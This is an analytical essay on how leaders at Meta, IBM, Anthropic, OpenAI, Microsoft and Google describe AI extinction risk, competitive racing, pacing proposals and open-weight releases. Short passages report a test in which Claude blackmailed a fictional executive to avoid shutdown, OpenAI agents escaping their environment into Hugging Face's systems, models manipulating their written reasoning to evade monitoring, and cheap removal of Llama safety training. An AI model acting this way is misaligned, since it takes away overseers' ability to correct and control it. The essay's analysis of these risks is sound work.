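Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025. The Decoder noted that he had not signed the extinction statement. While at Meta, LeCun made three main arguments.

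One argument was that current AI designs are far from human-level intelligence. LeCun told the Financial Times in October 2023 that debating existential risk was premature until someone had a design that could learn as well as a cat. On this view, language models are fluent because they have absorbed so much text, but they understand little about the physical world and plan badly.

This argument has lost much of its force. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. LeCun could still be right that a cat learns about the physical world more efficiently. But *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) points out that AI can become very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, without matching all of them. Skill at breaking into computers may matter more than physical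 skill.

In a 2019 essay, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. They traced that wish to human evolution and argued that machines would not have it unless people built it in. The usual reply is that an AI system could seek power without any instinct for it, because acquiring money and computing power and avoiding being switched off would help it reach almost any ambitious goal. Tests have produced small examples, including one disclosed by Anthropic in which its Claude model blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid a shutdown. This shows that the behavior is possible, but a staged test is poor evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

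Finally, LeCun argued that engineers can make AI safe step by step, as they did with jet engines. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a jet engine safe, because nobody had built one. He proposed a system that plans its actions to meet an objective and cannot break its built-in limits.

This argument has two problems. Engineers can study a crashed plane and improve the next one, but they may not get another try after losing control of a very capable AI system. The leading companies are also not building what LeCun proposed, so even if his design would be safe, that doesn't make the systems they deploy safe. They train their models on enormous amounts of data and examples, a process Pachocki describes as growing them more than designing them, and then try to work out what they have made.

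LeCun's step-by-step argument has some support from 2026. OpenAI paused part of its frontier development after its agents broke out of their intended environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The failure was serious, but it came early enough for people to respond. LeCun's argument works if most failures are like this one and companies slow down when they happen.

### IBM and the argument from present harms

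IBM has emphasized the harm that particular uses of AI can do now. Christina Montgomery, then its chief privacy and trust officer, testified to the US Senate alongside Altman in May 2023. She asked for rules on specific uses, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and contrasted a chatbot that recommends restaurants with a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job. This emphasis is natural for a company that sells AI to banks and employers and trains no frontier models, and it doesn't imply that IBM thinks extinction is impossible.

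Other critics have argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from people already harmed by AI. The linguist Emily Bender made this objection to the 2023 statement. In June 2026 Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, argued that the real danger was already here, in job losses, surveillance and concentrated power, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*.

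Hendrycks replied in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments and companies need to address both immediate risks, such as misinformation, and the threat of extinction. The two concerns share some remedies. The pause letter's signers asked for independent audits, labels on AI-generated content and liability for harm, all of which would help people whom AI is hurting today. The two concerns conflict more over money and political attention. Rules on AI in hiring, for instance, would do nothing about a dangerous model that a lab had not yet released.

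### Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"

Amodei set out Anthropic's fears at length in January 2026. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asks readers to imagine that 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear in one country in about 2027. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about, and gives five answers:

- The minds might have hostile aims of their own.
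- Terrorists might use them to cause mass destruction.
- A dictator or a company might use them to seize power.
- They might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, even if they were peaceful.
- They might change the world so quickly that it became unstable in other ways.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted Amodei's warning that a biological attack could cause "casualties potentially in the millions or more". Amodei also listed AI companies as a danger, because they could use their products to manipulate huge numbers of people.

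Amodei partly agrees with LeCun about whether AI would develop hostile aims. He rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AI seek power, because he considers the argument about incentives behind it too loose to prove it. In his experience, neat theories about how models will behave often turn out to be wrong. He also says that models pick up many humanlike traits from their training data and do not single-mindedly pursue one goal.

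But Amodei thinks this unpredictability is itself dangerous. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, take a moral idea to a murderous extreme, or conclude that it is playing a video game where it must defeat everyone else. Testing might not reveal the problem, because models can behave differently in different circumstances. He calls misalignment, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, "a real risk with a measurable probability". He believes "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

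Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considered Amodei's essay partly a marketing message, because its remedies included features that set Claude apart from its competitors. Kahn did not think Amodei was insincere, and noted that he had voiced similar worries for years. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought Amodei had played down the danger. Zvi objected that Amodei considered AI at about the level of a Nobel Prize winner and wrote as if progress would mostly stop there. Amodei's optimism may depend on that assumption, since defenses that work against brilliant humans may fail against something far more intelligent.

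In his January essay, Amodei asked governments only for limited rules while evidence accumulated. By September he was calling for slower development, so the essay reflects his fears better than his current policy views.

### Pachocki's warning from OpenAI

OpenAI sounded fairly confident in June 2026. According to The Star, it treated recursive self-improvement as a goal, predicted it would happen by March 2028, and argued that society could make AI safe as it had made cars safe with seatbelts and speed limits.

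Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expressed much more worry on September 6, when he wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep expanding its systems responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. He called for "extreme caution" and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

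Pachocki gave two technical reasons. Researchers have no good theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, so they can't be sure that good behavior will last. They have therefore relied on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. That method is becoming less reliable because newer models can manipulate their written reasoning and can solve more problems without writing anything down.

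He also saw a strong argument for continuing, because defenders need very capable AI to protect computer systems and stop rogue agents, but he did not want that need to become "an excuse for recklessness". Pachocki wrote about humans losing control of the future but gave no probability of extinction. OpenAI stressed in a separate post that people still set its research priorities. It added that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had needed human help, Fortune (2026) reported.

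### Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg

Hassabis has consistently described the risk as real but hard to measure. On Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, he declined to give a number and called the chance of catastrophe non-zero and probably not negligible.

Musk has warned that AI could "go Terminator". In 2023, he presented xAI as partly an attempt to prevent human extinction, according to Fortune (2023).

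In 2017 Zuckerberg called predictions of an AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible", but in July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He has not joined the other chief executives in saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

A few people at the companies have given probabilities:

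| Person | Date | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | March 2024 | AI ends humanity | About 10% to 20% |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |

These are personal judgments about different outcomes. Amodei's higher figure doesn't show that he is more worried than Hubinger, because things could go very badly without killing everyone.

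### Where staff and their companies differ

Hubinger gave his estimate in support of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned. Coxon announced on September 8, 2026 that he was leaving because OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and believed it was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, according to Axios.

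Amodei's statement that "our odds are good" is compatible with Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction, which leaves a 90% chance of survival. Hubinger and Coxon seem to agree about much of the danger, but they differ over whether a worried researcher does more good inside a leading lab or outside it.

At Meta the gap is between Zuckerberg and his chief scientist, who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing.

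## What have Microsoft and Google said about competing with each other?

Microsoft announced in February 2023 that a race had begun, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, seemed to enjoy it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was uneasy about the word "race" but was telling his staff to hurry. In September 2026, Nadella and Demis Hassabis, by then the chairman of Google DeepMind, both spoke in favor of pacing.

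### Microsoft's challenge

Microsoft was worried about its competitors' AI long before ChatGPT. In 2019 Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, sent Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates a four-page email with the subject line "thoughts on OpenAI". Confino (2024) reported that competitors' progress had made Scott "very, very worried". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year, so fear of falling behind was part of the partnership from the start.

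On February 7, 2023, Microsoft unveiled a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. "The race starts today," Nadella told reporters, according to Platformer's *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race*. Allyn (2023) quoted a longer version, "a race starts today in terms of what you can expect", which sounds more like a promise of new features. But Nadella also said, "We're going to move fast" (Goldman, 2023, *The 'Race Starts Today' in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing*).

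He meant the race for search. Nadella told CBS that week that it was a new race in "the largest software category" (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*). In a launch-day interview, published in full in Patel's *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*, he called Google "the 800-pound gorilla" and said he hoped Microsoft's product would make it want to dance. He added, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

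The taunt had a commercial calculation behind it. Microsoft had little to lose by starting a race in search, where Bing had slightly over 3% of the market and Google had about 93%. An AI-written answer costs more to produce than a list of links, and Google would bear that extra cost on about thirty times as many searches as Microsoft. When Patel brought up the cost, Nadella replied that every user Microsoft won would add to its profit, while "someone else has to play to protect it all".

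Nadella did talk about safety that day. O'Brien (2023), in *Microsoft CEO says it's important for AI to have 'human preferences'*, reported that he wanted AI to have both human preferences and "societal norms". He told Patel that safety came down to "everyday engineering practice", in which people guide the model's training and filters catch harmful or biased answers. Microsoft had long done similar work to keep harmful pages out of search results. This is a sensible way to deal with offensive or inaccurate answers, which engineers can find and correct, but it is less helpful for dangers that appear only once or too late to correct.

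Bing did not take much of the market from Google. In October 2023, Nadella testified at Google's antitrust trial that even ChatGPT had not helped Bing's share (Naishadham, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google*). He blamed unfair tactics by Google, and Microsoft stood to gain if the court agreed. He also called his earlier challenge to Google "exuberance" (The Decoder, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search*).

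### Google's response

According to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), Pichai had decided within nine days of ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, to prepare a set of AI products immediately. He assigned Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, to persuade the executives who reviewed new technology to agree.

In January, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) relayed reports that Google had issued a "code red" about launching AI products. The company had also proposed a "green lane", a quicker process for assessing and reducing possible harms. Google said in an internal presentation that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing AI.

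At the end of March, Newton and Roose (2023) asked Pichai about both reports in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*. He laughed and said, "I did not issue a code red." But he said other people at Google had probably sent emails using the phrase, and that he was asking teams "to move with urgency". He described the green lane as a way to remove bottlenecks in a large company, and said Google's commitment to safety was "unwavering".

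Pichai's defense is reasonable in that a company can remove delays without removing checks. But it does not explain the plan to recalibrate risk, because a company can review the same dangers faster without changing the level of risk it accepts.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, the day before the Bing event. Pichai wrote in *An important next step on our AI journey* that it was critical to bring such products to the world "in a bold and responsible way". Google has used versions of this phrase since. The phrase doesn't specify which takes priority when boldness and responsibility conflict, so its meaning depends on particular decisions.

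One such decision was to run Bard on a lightweight version of LaMDA, Google's language model for dialogue. Google gave Bard first to selected testers. Pichai told Newton and Roose that Google had entered "a souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars, because it did not want to release a more capable model before it could handle one well. The decision hurt Bard's reception, as early reviewers found it disappointing compared with ChatGPT.

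Investors gave Google reasons both to check its products more carefully and to release more of them. Bove reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than $100 billion in market value when Bard made a factual error in a promotional video. But investors were also worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft.

Pichai described the competition more carefully than Nadella did. He told Newton and Roose that he sometimes became concerned when people used the word "race" and talked about being first, because the technology could do serious harm. In a May 2023 article for the Financial Times, reprinted in Today in the Markets' *Google CEO*, he objected to reducing the moment to "just a competitive AI race" and wrote that "the race to build AI responsibly" mattered more.

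In May 2025, when an interviewer asked about the heads of competing companies, Pichai joked that "only one of them has invited me to a dance", Fortune (2025) reported.

### What staff wrote and heard in private

In April 2023 the New York Times published an investigation of how Microsoft and Google had prepared their chatbots. Its sources were internal documents and 15 current and former employees. Communications Today reprinted it as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

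The best-known quotation comes from an email that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, sent in March 2023. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about "things that can be fixed later", because when the industry turns to a new kind of technology, whichever company launches first tends to stay ahead for good, simply because of its early start. He added that a lead of a few weeks could sometimes be enough.

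Schillace was telling people to postpone problems they could repair, as most software companies do, not to ignore every danger. But someone has to decide which problems are repairable, and a company that thinks a few weeks will settle the contest has little time to find out. Microsoft's experience in search also did not support his claim about being first. It was first with an AI search engine, but by October its chief executive was testifying that this had not won it market share. ChatGPT supports the claim better, since it came before both Bing's chatbot and Bard and is still OpenAI's main product.

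After ChatGPT's release, Walker met the executives on Google's Advanced Technology Review Council and told them that Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI. The often-quoted phrase from this meeting, "Let's get in line," is Jen Gennai's recollection of what Walker said. Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, was recorded describing the meeting to her staff. She also said that some executives at the meeting insisted they would maintain safety standards.

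In March 2023, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's release, because they believed Bard produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. Two people familiar with the process said that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. But Gennai told the newspaper that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether it should go ahead, and that she had "actually added more risks and harms".

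The two accounts agree that the recommendation was removed. If Gennai is right about the rules, Google's reviewers could describe a product's dangers but could not advise against releasing it, which is a weakness in the review process even if everyone involved acted properly.

Microsoft had received similar warnings about ten months before Bard's launch, when ethicists and other employees wrote that a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Five current and former employees said Microsoft did not consistently enforce its own guidelines on responsible AI. In October 2022 the company moved most members of its Ethics and Society team to other groups, and in March 2023 it laid off the rest.

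Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. She said experts from across the company had worked on Bing, and that six years of preparation had let Microsoft "move nimbly and thoughtfully". Moving ethicists into product teams can bring them closer to important decisions, but it can also leave them working for managers whose main goal is to launch on time. Some of Microsoft's former ethics staff spent those months in daily meetings with a team hurrying to finish Bing.

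### Did they release their chatbots too early?

El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a researcher who resigned from Google in 2023, called what was happening "premature deployment". He had written a paper that used mathematical theorems to argue that the biggest models are more vulnerable to cyberattacks and create unusual privacy risks. When Google's reviewers asked for substantial changes, he refused and published it through a French university.

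Google's earlier behavior supports the charge. In 2020, when no competitor had a chatbot on the market, Google announced one called Meena, which was similar to Bard. It decided Meena was too risky to release, according to three people with knowledge of the process. Later that year it blocked two of its leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, from publishing a paper warning that language models could produce abusive or discriminatory text.

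After Microsoft launched its chatbot, users reported inaccurate answers, and within weeks the company put new limits on it, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google’s Cautious Approach to Artificial Intelligence*.

The companies' main reply is that gradual release teaches them how to make a product safe. Google called Bard an experiment when it opened the chatbot to the public in the United States and Britain on March 21, and wrote in *Try Bard and share your feedback* that feedback from more people was the next critical step in improving it. Google also capped the length of conversations. Pichai made a broader argument when Newton and Roose asked whether OpenAI had been reckless to release ChatGPT. He said no, and that it was reasonable to think an early release would "give society a chance to understand, adapt".

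Bing's first weeks are some evidence for this, because Microsoft learned about a problem from users and acted on it while many people were still on the waiting list. Few internal testers would ask a chatbot as many strange questions as the public does.

The argument also depends on how gradual a release is. A company can limit the number of users or the power of the model. Google did both with Bard. Microsoft limited the number of users, but Nadella told Patel that the new Bing ran on a "next-generation" model, more powerful than the one behind ChatGPT. When Patel asked if it was GPT-4, Nadella declined to answer. The model was GPT-4, so Microsoft's testers were using it about five weeks before OpenAI announced it, in a product Microsoft had just presented to the press.

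Releasing a product to learn from its mistakes works best when the mistakes are small, visible and easy to correct. A user who gets a wrong answer about a restaurant may notice and complain. People who read disinformation written with a chatbot usually don't know where it came from, so they can't report it. Microsoft's own staff had described such disinformation as a danger. Public release also can't reveal much about a model that a lab uses only internally.

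Google held back Meena in 2020 but released Bard in 2023. Competition may have made it accept more risk, or it may have learned from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Pichai told Newton and Roose that Google had perhaps looked more at where such models go wrong, while ChatGPT's users were seeing their potential. If millions of people had used a similar chatbot without disaster, a careful company could reasonably have become more willing to release one.

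Both probably played a part, but competition explains the timing better. Pichai gave his order within nine days of ChatGPT's release. By then it was clearly popular, but it was far too early to tell whether it was harmless.

### Spending, the "final race" and weapons

Pichai's most quoted remark about competition since then came on Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024. A Barclays analyst asked whether the industry might soon have more AI computing capacity than it needed. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us" (Alphabet, *2024 Q2 Earnings Call*, 2024).

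He reasoned that building too few data centers would hurt Google much more than building too many. Google could use any extra data centers for search, YouTube or cloud customers, because the equipment lasts a long time and has many uses, but with too few it could lose its leading position in an important technology. Companies normally weigh investments this way. The remark is about financial risk to Google, and people misuse it when they present it as a claim that moving slowly is more dangerous than moving fast.

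The investment seems to have paid off. Pichai (2026) reported in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Alphabet's revenue had grown 24% in a year and its cloud revenue 82%. But if every large company reasons as Pichai did, they will all buy more computing power, and much of it will become available for training more capable models.

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, was much blunter in a February 2025 memo to the staff who build Gemini, Google's family of AI models. He recommended that they work about 60 hours a week and come to the office at least every weekday. His central claim was that "the final race to AGI is afoot" (Ma, 2025, *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*). Brin thought Google could win, but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts.

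The Verge's *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'* published the full text, in which Brin predicted that "AGI will happen with takeoff, when the AI improves itself." He thought this would take a lot of human help at first, so he wanted Google's staff to use the company's own AI to become the world's most efficient programmers and AI scientists. This is an early description of recursive self-improvement as a goal. It may also explain why he called the race "final", since the winner's lead could keep growing.

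Brin also complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts", meaning they blocked or avoided too many requests. He wanted the company to "trust our users". The complaint is fair for filters that block harmless questions, which annoy users without making a chatbot safer, but other filters prevent people from getting dangerous help. Brin did not distinguish between the two, and safety does not come up anywhere else in the memo.

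Of all the statements by Microsoft and Google, Brin's memo comes closest to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's strict definition of racing to AGI, in which the wish to get there first drives a company's decisions. But Brin, an influential Google founder, was writing to motivate staff, and his only formal role was on Alphabet's board. The New York Times reported that the memo did not change Google's official rule of three days a week in the office. The memo is strong evidence of what Brin wanted, but weaker evidence of how Google DeepMind made its decisions.

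That same month, on February 4, 2025, Google announced new AI principles that dropped two earlier promises. It had promised not to build weapons, or other technology designed mainly to injure people. It had also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", according to Newsio (2025). Google adopted the original principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to help identify targets.

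Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" (Fortune, 2025) and that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Both men had signed the statement on the risk of extinction less than two years earlier.

The competition they described was between countries and had little to do with Microsoft. If democracies need advanced AI to defend themselves, companies in those countries have a reason to help their armed forces, and a complete ban on weapons work would prevent that. This is a serious argument for changing the first promise but a poor one for dropping the second. A democracy can compete without surveillance that breaks international norms, so Google could have allowed some military work and still kept the second promise.

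Google kept its voluntary pledge for about seven years and then removed it by editing a web page. Google (2026) wrote in its latest responsibility report that the revised principles still guide its work.

### Microsoft in 2026

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, now runs Microsoft's AI division. In November 2025 he set out a goal he calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that works only to serve people and has limits on what it can do on its own. He favors systems built to solve particular problems, such as those in medicine, and he rejected the idea of a race to AGI. He also asked publicly how certain anyone could be that people would keep control of such systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can’t Slow the Race*.

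An AI system with limited independence and a narrow purpose should be easier to control than one that can pursue any goal. But customers may pay more for systems that do more without supervision, which would put pressure on Microsoft to loosen those limits. Even if Suleyman rejects the idea of a race, his team still competes with other AI companies for the same researchers and customers.

Nadella gave Microsoft's view of pacing in September 2026, after Amodei published his plan for slower development. In a social media post quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Nadella wrote that AI that does not both help humanity and stay under human control is "not worth pursuing". He welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators. But he wrote that pacing "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and needs broad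 representation from different countries and fields, including universities.

A good argument supports that objection. If three or four labs agreed on how fast AI should advance, they would be deciding for everyone else and might choose a pace that protected their own position. Outsiders would have trouble telling a safety agreement from an agreement not to compete.

The objection also serves Microsoft's interests. The company relies on partners for the most capable models, so an agreement among the leading labs could determine what it can sell, perhaps without giving it a vote. But a larger, more representative group would usually take longer to agree, and if the danger is as close as Amodei believes, it could finish too late. One solution would be for a few labs to start slowing down immediately while a broader body worked out permanent rules.

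In an essay responding to Amodei's, Suleyman agreed with the aim of developing advanced AI safely, but criticized companies for presenting their models as if they were human, naming Anthropic's Claude as an example. He called controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity "already an immense challenge" and thought that presenting models this way made the safety risks worse.

Presenting a model as humanlike could add to the danger. People who think of a model as a person may trust it too much or hesitate to shut it down, and a model trained to think of itself as a person with interests might be more likely to protect those interests. But if Amodei is right that models pick up humanlike traits from their training data, presenting a model as a plain tool would change how users saw it more than how it behaved. Suleyman's criticism also fits Microsoft's business, since the company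 sells AI mostly as an assistant inside office software.

### Google in 2026

In 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body for frontier AI that would develop methods for assessing AI models and test them in areas that matter for national security. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision and is funded by the firms it regulates. Hassabis wrote that the AI industry would probably need to fund the new body, because otherwise it might not "attract world-class technical talent" or have enough computing power for large tests.

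The funding is the most practical part of the proposal and the easiest to attack. Government agencies struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and testing a frontier model requires expensive computing. But a body that depends on a few large companies for money may be reluctant to fail their products. Compulsory fees would reduce this problem, because a company could not threaten to stop paying after a bad result. Giving the companies a minority of the votes on the board would also reduce it. Small developers might still find the tests expensive, which would invite accusations of regulatory capture.

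On September 12, 2026, nine hours after Amodei published his essay, Hassabis endorsed it. "The details need working through, but the direction is correct," he wrote, as quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). This fits what Hassabis had said in Davos in January, when he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and what Pichai had told Newton and Roose in 2023. When they suggested that he could simply email his engineers and announce a six-month break, Pichai asked what that would achieve if others did not stop. He saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved".

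Google's leaders have been fairly consistent in saying they are open to slowing down if others do too. Hassabis went a little further by endorsing a specific plan before its terms were settled. He was speaking as DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, but his social media post does not bind either organization.

Whether Google needs to slow down soon depends partly on how much AI is already speeding up its research, and Google's statements about this are mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, Decrypt reported. AI was writing most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, although its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing power and organizational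 investment.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, said in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in Google's recent gains, according to The News International.

Both statements could be true. AI research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, so a lab might need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. AI would then be a major cause of the gains even though the index showed no acceleration. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant only that researchers were using AI tools in the ordinary way, which is a much weaker claim than that AI is designing its own successor. The audiences also differed. A finding of steady progress reassures people who worry about a loss of control, while a claim that AI is improving itself impresses customers and investors.

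Google could clear up much of this by publishing how fast its research goes with and without AI help. For now, the October figures are more useful than the interview because outsiders can compare them with later reports. For instance, if the share of code changes that need a person fell from 88% to 50% within a year, that would be a warning even if the capability index were still rising steadily.

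### What does admitting to a race commit a company to?

A public statement about racing or pacing doesn't by itself commit a company to anything. Nadella could announce a race for search users in 2023 without promising to release any particular model, and he could welcome pacing in 2026 without delaying one. As in the two-firm example, companies that talk about the problem still gain from going fast.

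Such statements can still matter in a stag hunt, where a company may keep racing only because it doubts that the others would stop. Hassabis's endorsement, which came on the same day as similar posts by Altman and Musk, gave each company some reason to think the others might cooperate. But a company that meant to keep racing could make the same statement, because it would also want its rivals to slow down. To tell the difference, competitors and the public need to see some action that a company would be unwilling to take if it meant to keep racing.

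| Speaker and date | Position | What outsiders could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Pichai, March 2023 | A pause can't work without governments | Google's support for laws that bind every frontier developer, including Google |
| Nadella, September 2026 | Microsoft welcomes deliberate pacing | A Microsoft model, or a partner's model in a Microsoft product, that the company delays for safety reasons |
| Nadella, September 2026 | Embedded evaluators are a good idea | Evaluators working inside Microsoft with access like an employee's |
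| Hassabis, 2026 | The industry should fund a standards body | Money from Google, and publication of test results that are bad for it |
| Hassabis, September 2026 | Amodei's direction is correct | A slower schedule for developing Gemini's capabilities |

A company that explains its speed by pointing to its rivals should want rules that make all of them more careful. If Google opposed every such rule, that would suggest competition was an excuse. It could still reasonably oppose a particular law that was badly written or left out some developers. In 2023, Pichai warned that AI was "too important an area not to regulate well".

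Microsoft and Google also sell computing power to other AI developers. Nadella told Patel in 2023 that OpenAI, Inflection and Character.ai all used Microsoft's cloud, and Google announced a cloud partnership with Anthropic a few days before it announced Bard. Either company could slow the development of its own models while selling a customer the computing power to go faster. A cloud company's promise to pace AI development is therefore much stronger if it also covers what its largest customers can train.

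## Why does Meta argue for fast and wide release?

On September 15, 2026, three days after Amodei published his plan for slower development, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to join it. He thinks the greatest danger from AI is that a few companies or governments will control it, and he wants to prevent that by giving everyone access to powerful AI. Since 2024 he has argued that open models are safer because many people can inspect them, that wide access keeps power spread out, that delay deprives people of AI's benefits, and that every lab already has enough reason to be careful.

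These arguments support different policies. Meta can give billions of people access to a model through its apps without publishing the weights. Publishing weights also doesn't require a company to hurry to build the next model, so someone could accept Zuckerberg's case for openness and still want frontier development to slow down.

### The safety case for open models

Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024, on the day Meta released its Llama 3.1 models. In a passage reprinted in LWN's *Zuckerberg*, he wrote that open source would help society use AI "more evenly and safely".

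He treated accidents and deliberate misuse separately. He argued that open models should cause fewer accidents because outsiders can examine and test them. He said governments and large companies, which have more computing power than criminals, could use the same models to stop misuse. He also doubted that secrecy would keep models away from hostile states, since spies could steal the weights.

Openness has safety benefits. Outside researchers can experiment on an open model without asking permission, and can publish results its developer would dislike. Security teams can run one on their own computers in an emergency. Zuckerberg pointed out in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (August 10, 2026) that companies dealing with security incidents, such as Hugging Face, had recently used open models to repair weaknesses.

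Much of Zuckerberg's case rests on an imperfect comparison with open-source software. A programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. People who download Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model Meta released in August 2026, can alter it but don't get everything that went into making it, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objected in 2023 that Llama 2 didn't qualify because Meta restricted its use, as Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* noted.

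When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, the developers publish a fix, and everyone who installs it is safer. But if Meta discovered that a published model could help someone make a weapon, releasing a corrected version would not stop an attacker who kept the old one. Attackers can also remove a model's safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200.

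In 2024, Zuckerberg argued that people should compare the help a model gives a criminal with what the criminal could already find through a search engine. This is a sensible test, and a weak model can pass it easily. A model that can plan laboratory work or break into computers might fail it, and its weights would already be public by the time anyone found out.

Biological weapons are the hardest case for Zuckerberg's argument. He wrote in August 2026 that there were few precedents for judging this risk, and that if harmful examples emerged, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta could block dangerous requests to a model on its own servers the same day, but it could not do so once people had downloaded the weights.

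Zuckerberg also proposed that governments restrict the physical production and distribution of harmful materials and speed up the approval of new treatments. Those measures would help no matter which model an attacker used, including a foreign one outside Meta's control. But they would need to be in place before a dangerous model was published, and Zuckerberg did not make releasing such a model conditional on them.

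### From Llama to Muse

Meta's own practice has moved away from its 2024 position and partly back again.

| Date | Release or statement | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Weights for approved researchers only, but someone leaked them within about a week |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Free to download and use commercially, with restrictions; companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission |
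| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open weights |
| July 2025 | *Personal Superintelligence* | Zuckerberg says Meta must be careful about what it opens |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights; Meta also promises the weights of a version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 |

In 2024 Zuckerberg said Meta's models had to be open "generation after generation" to become the industry standard, Entrepreneur reported. A year later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less. Nine months later, Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark.

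Safety may have been part of the reason, but Meta's commercial interests had also changed. Zuckerberg had written in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so Meta could give Llama away without losing revenue, which OpenAI could not have done with its models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's AI the way Meta's apps depended on Apple's phones. Llama then "underwhelmed Silicon Valley" (Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*), and Meta hired a new research team. By July 2026 it was charging for Muse Spark 1.1, so releasing its best model's weights for free would now undercut its own sales.

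Zuckerberg gave a simpler explanation in August 2026, writing that Meta would resume releasing "some" open models now that its new lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, was up and running. All three explanations are consistent with Meta publishing a smaller model and selling a better one. To show that safety decides which models it releases openly, Meta could state in advance which test results would stop it from publishing a model's weights.

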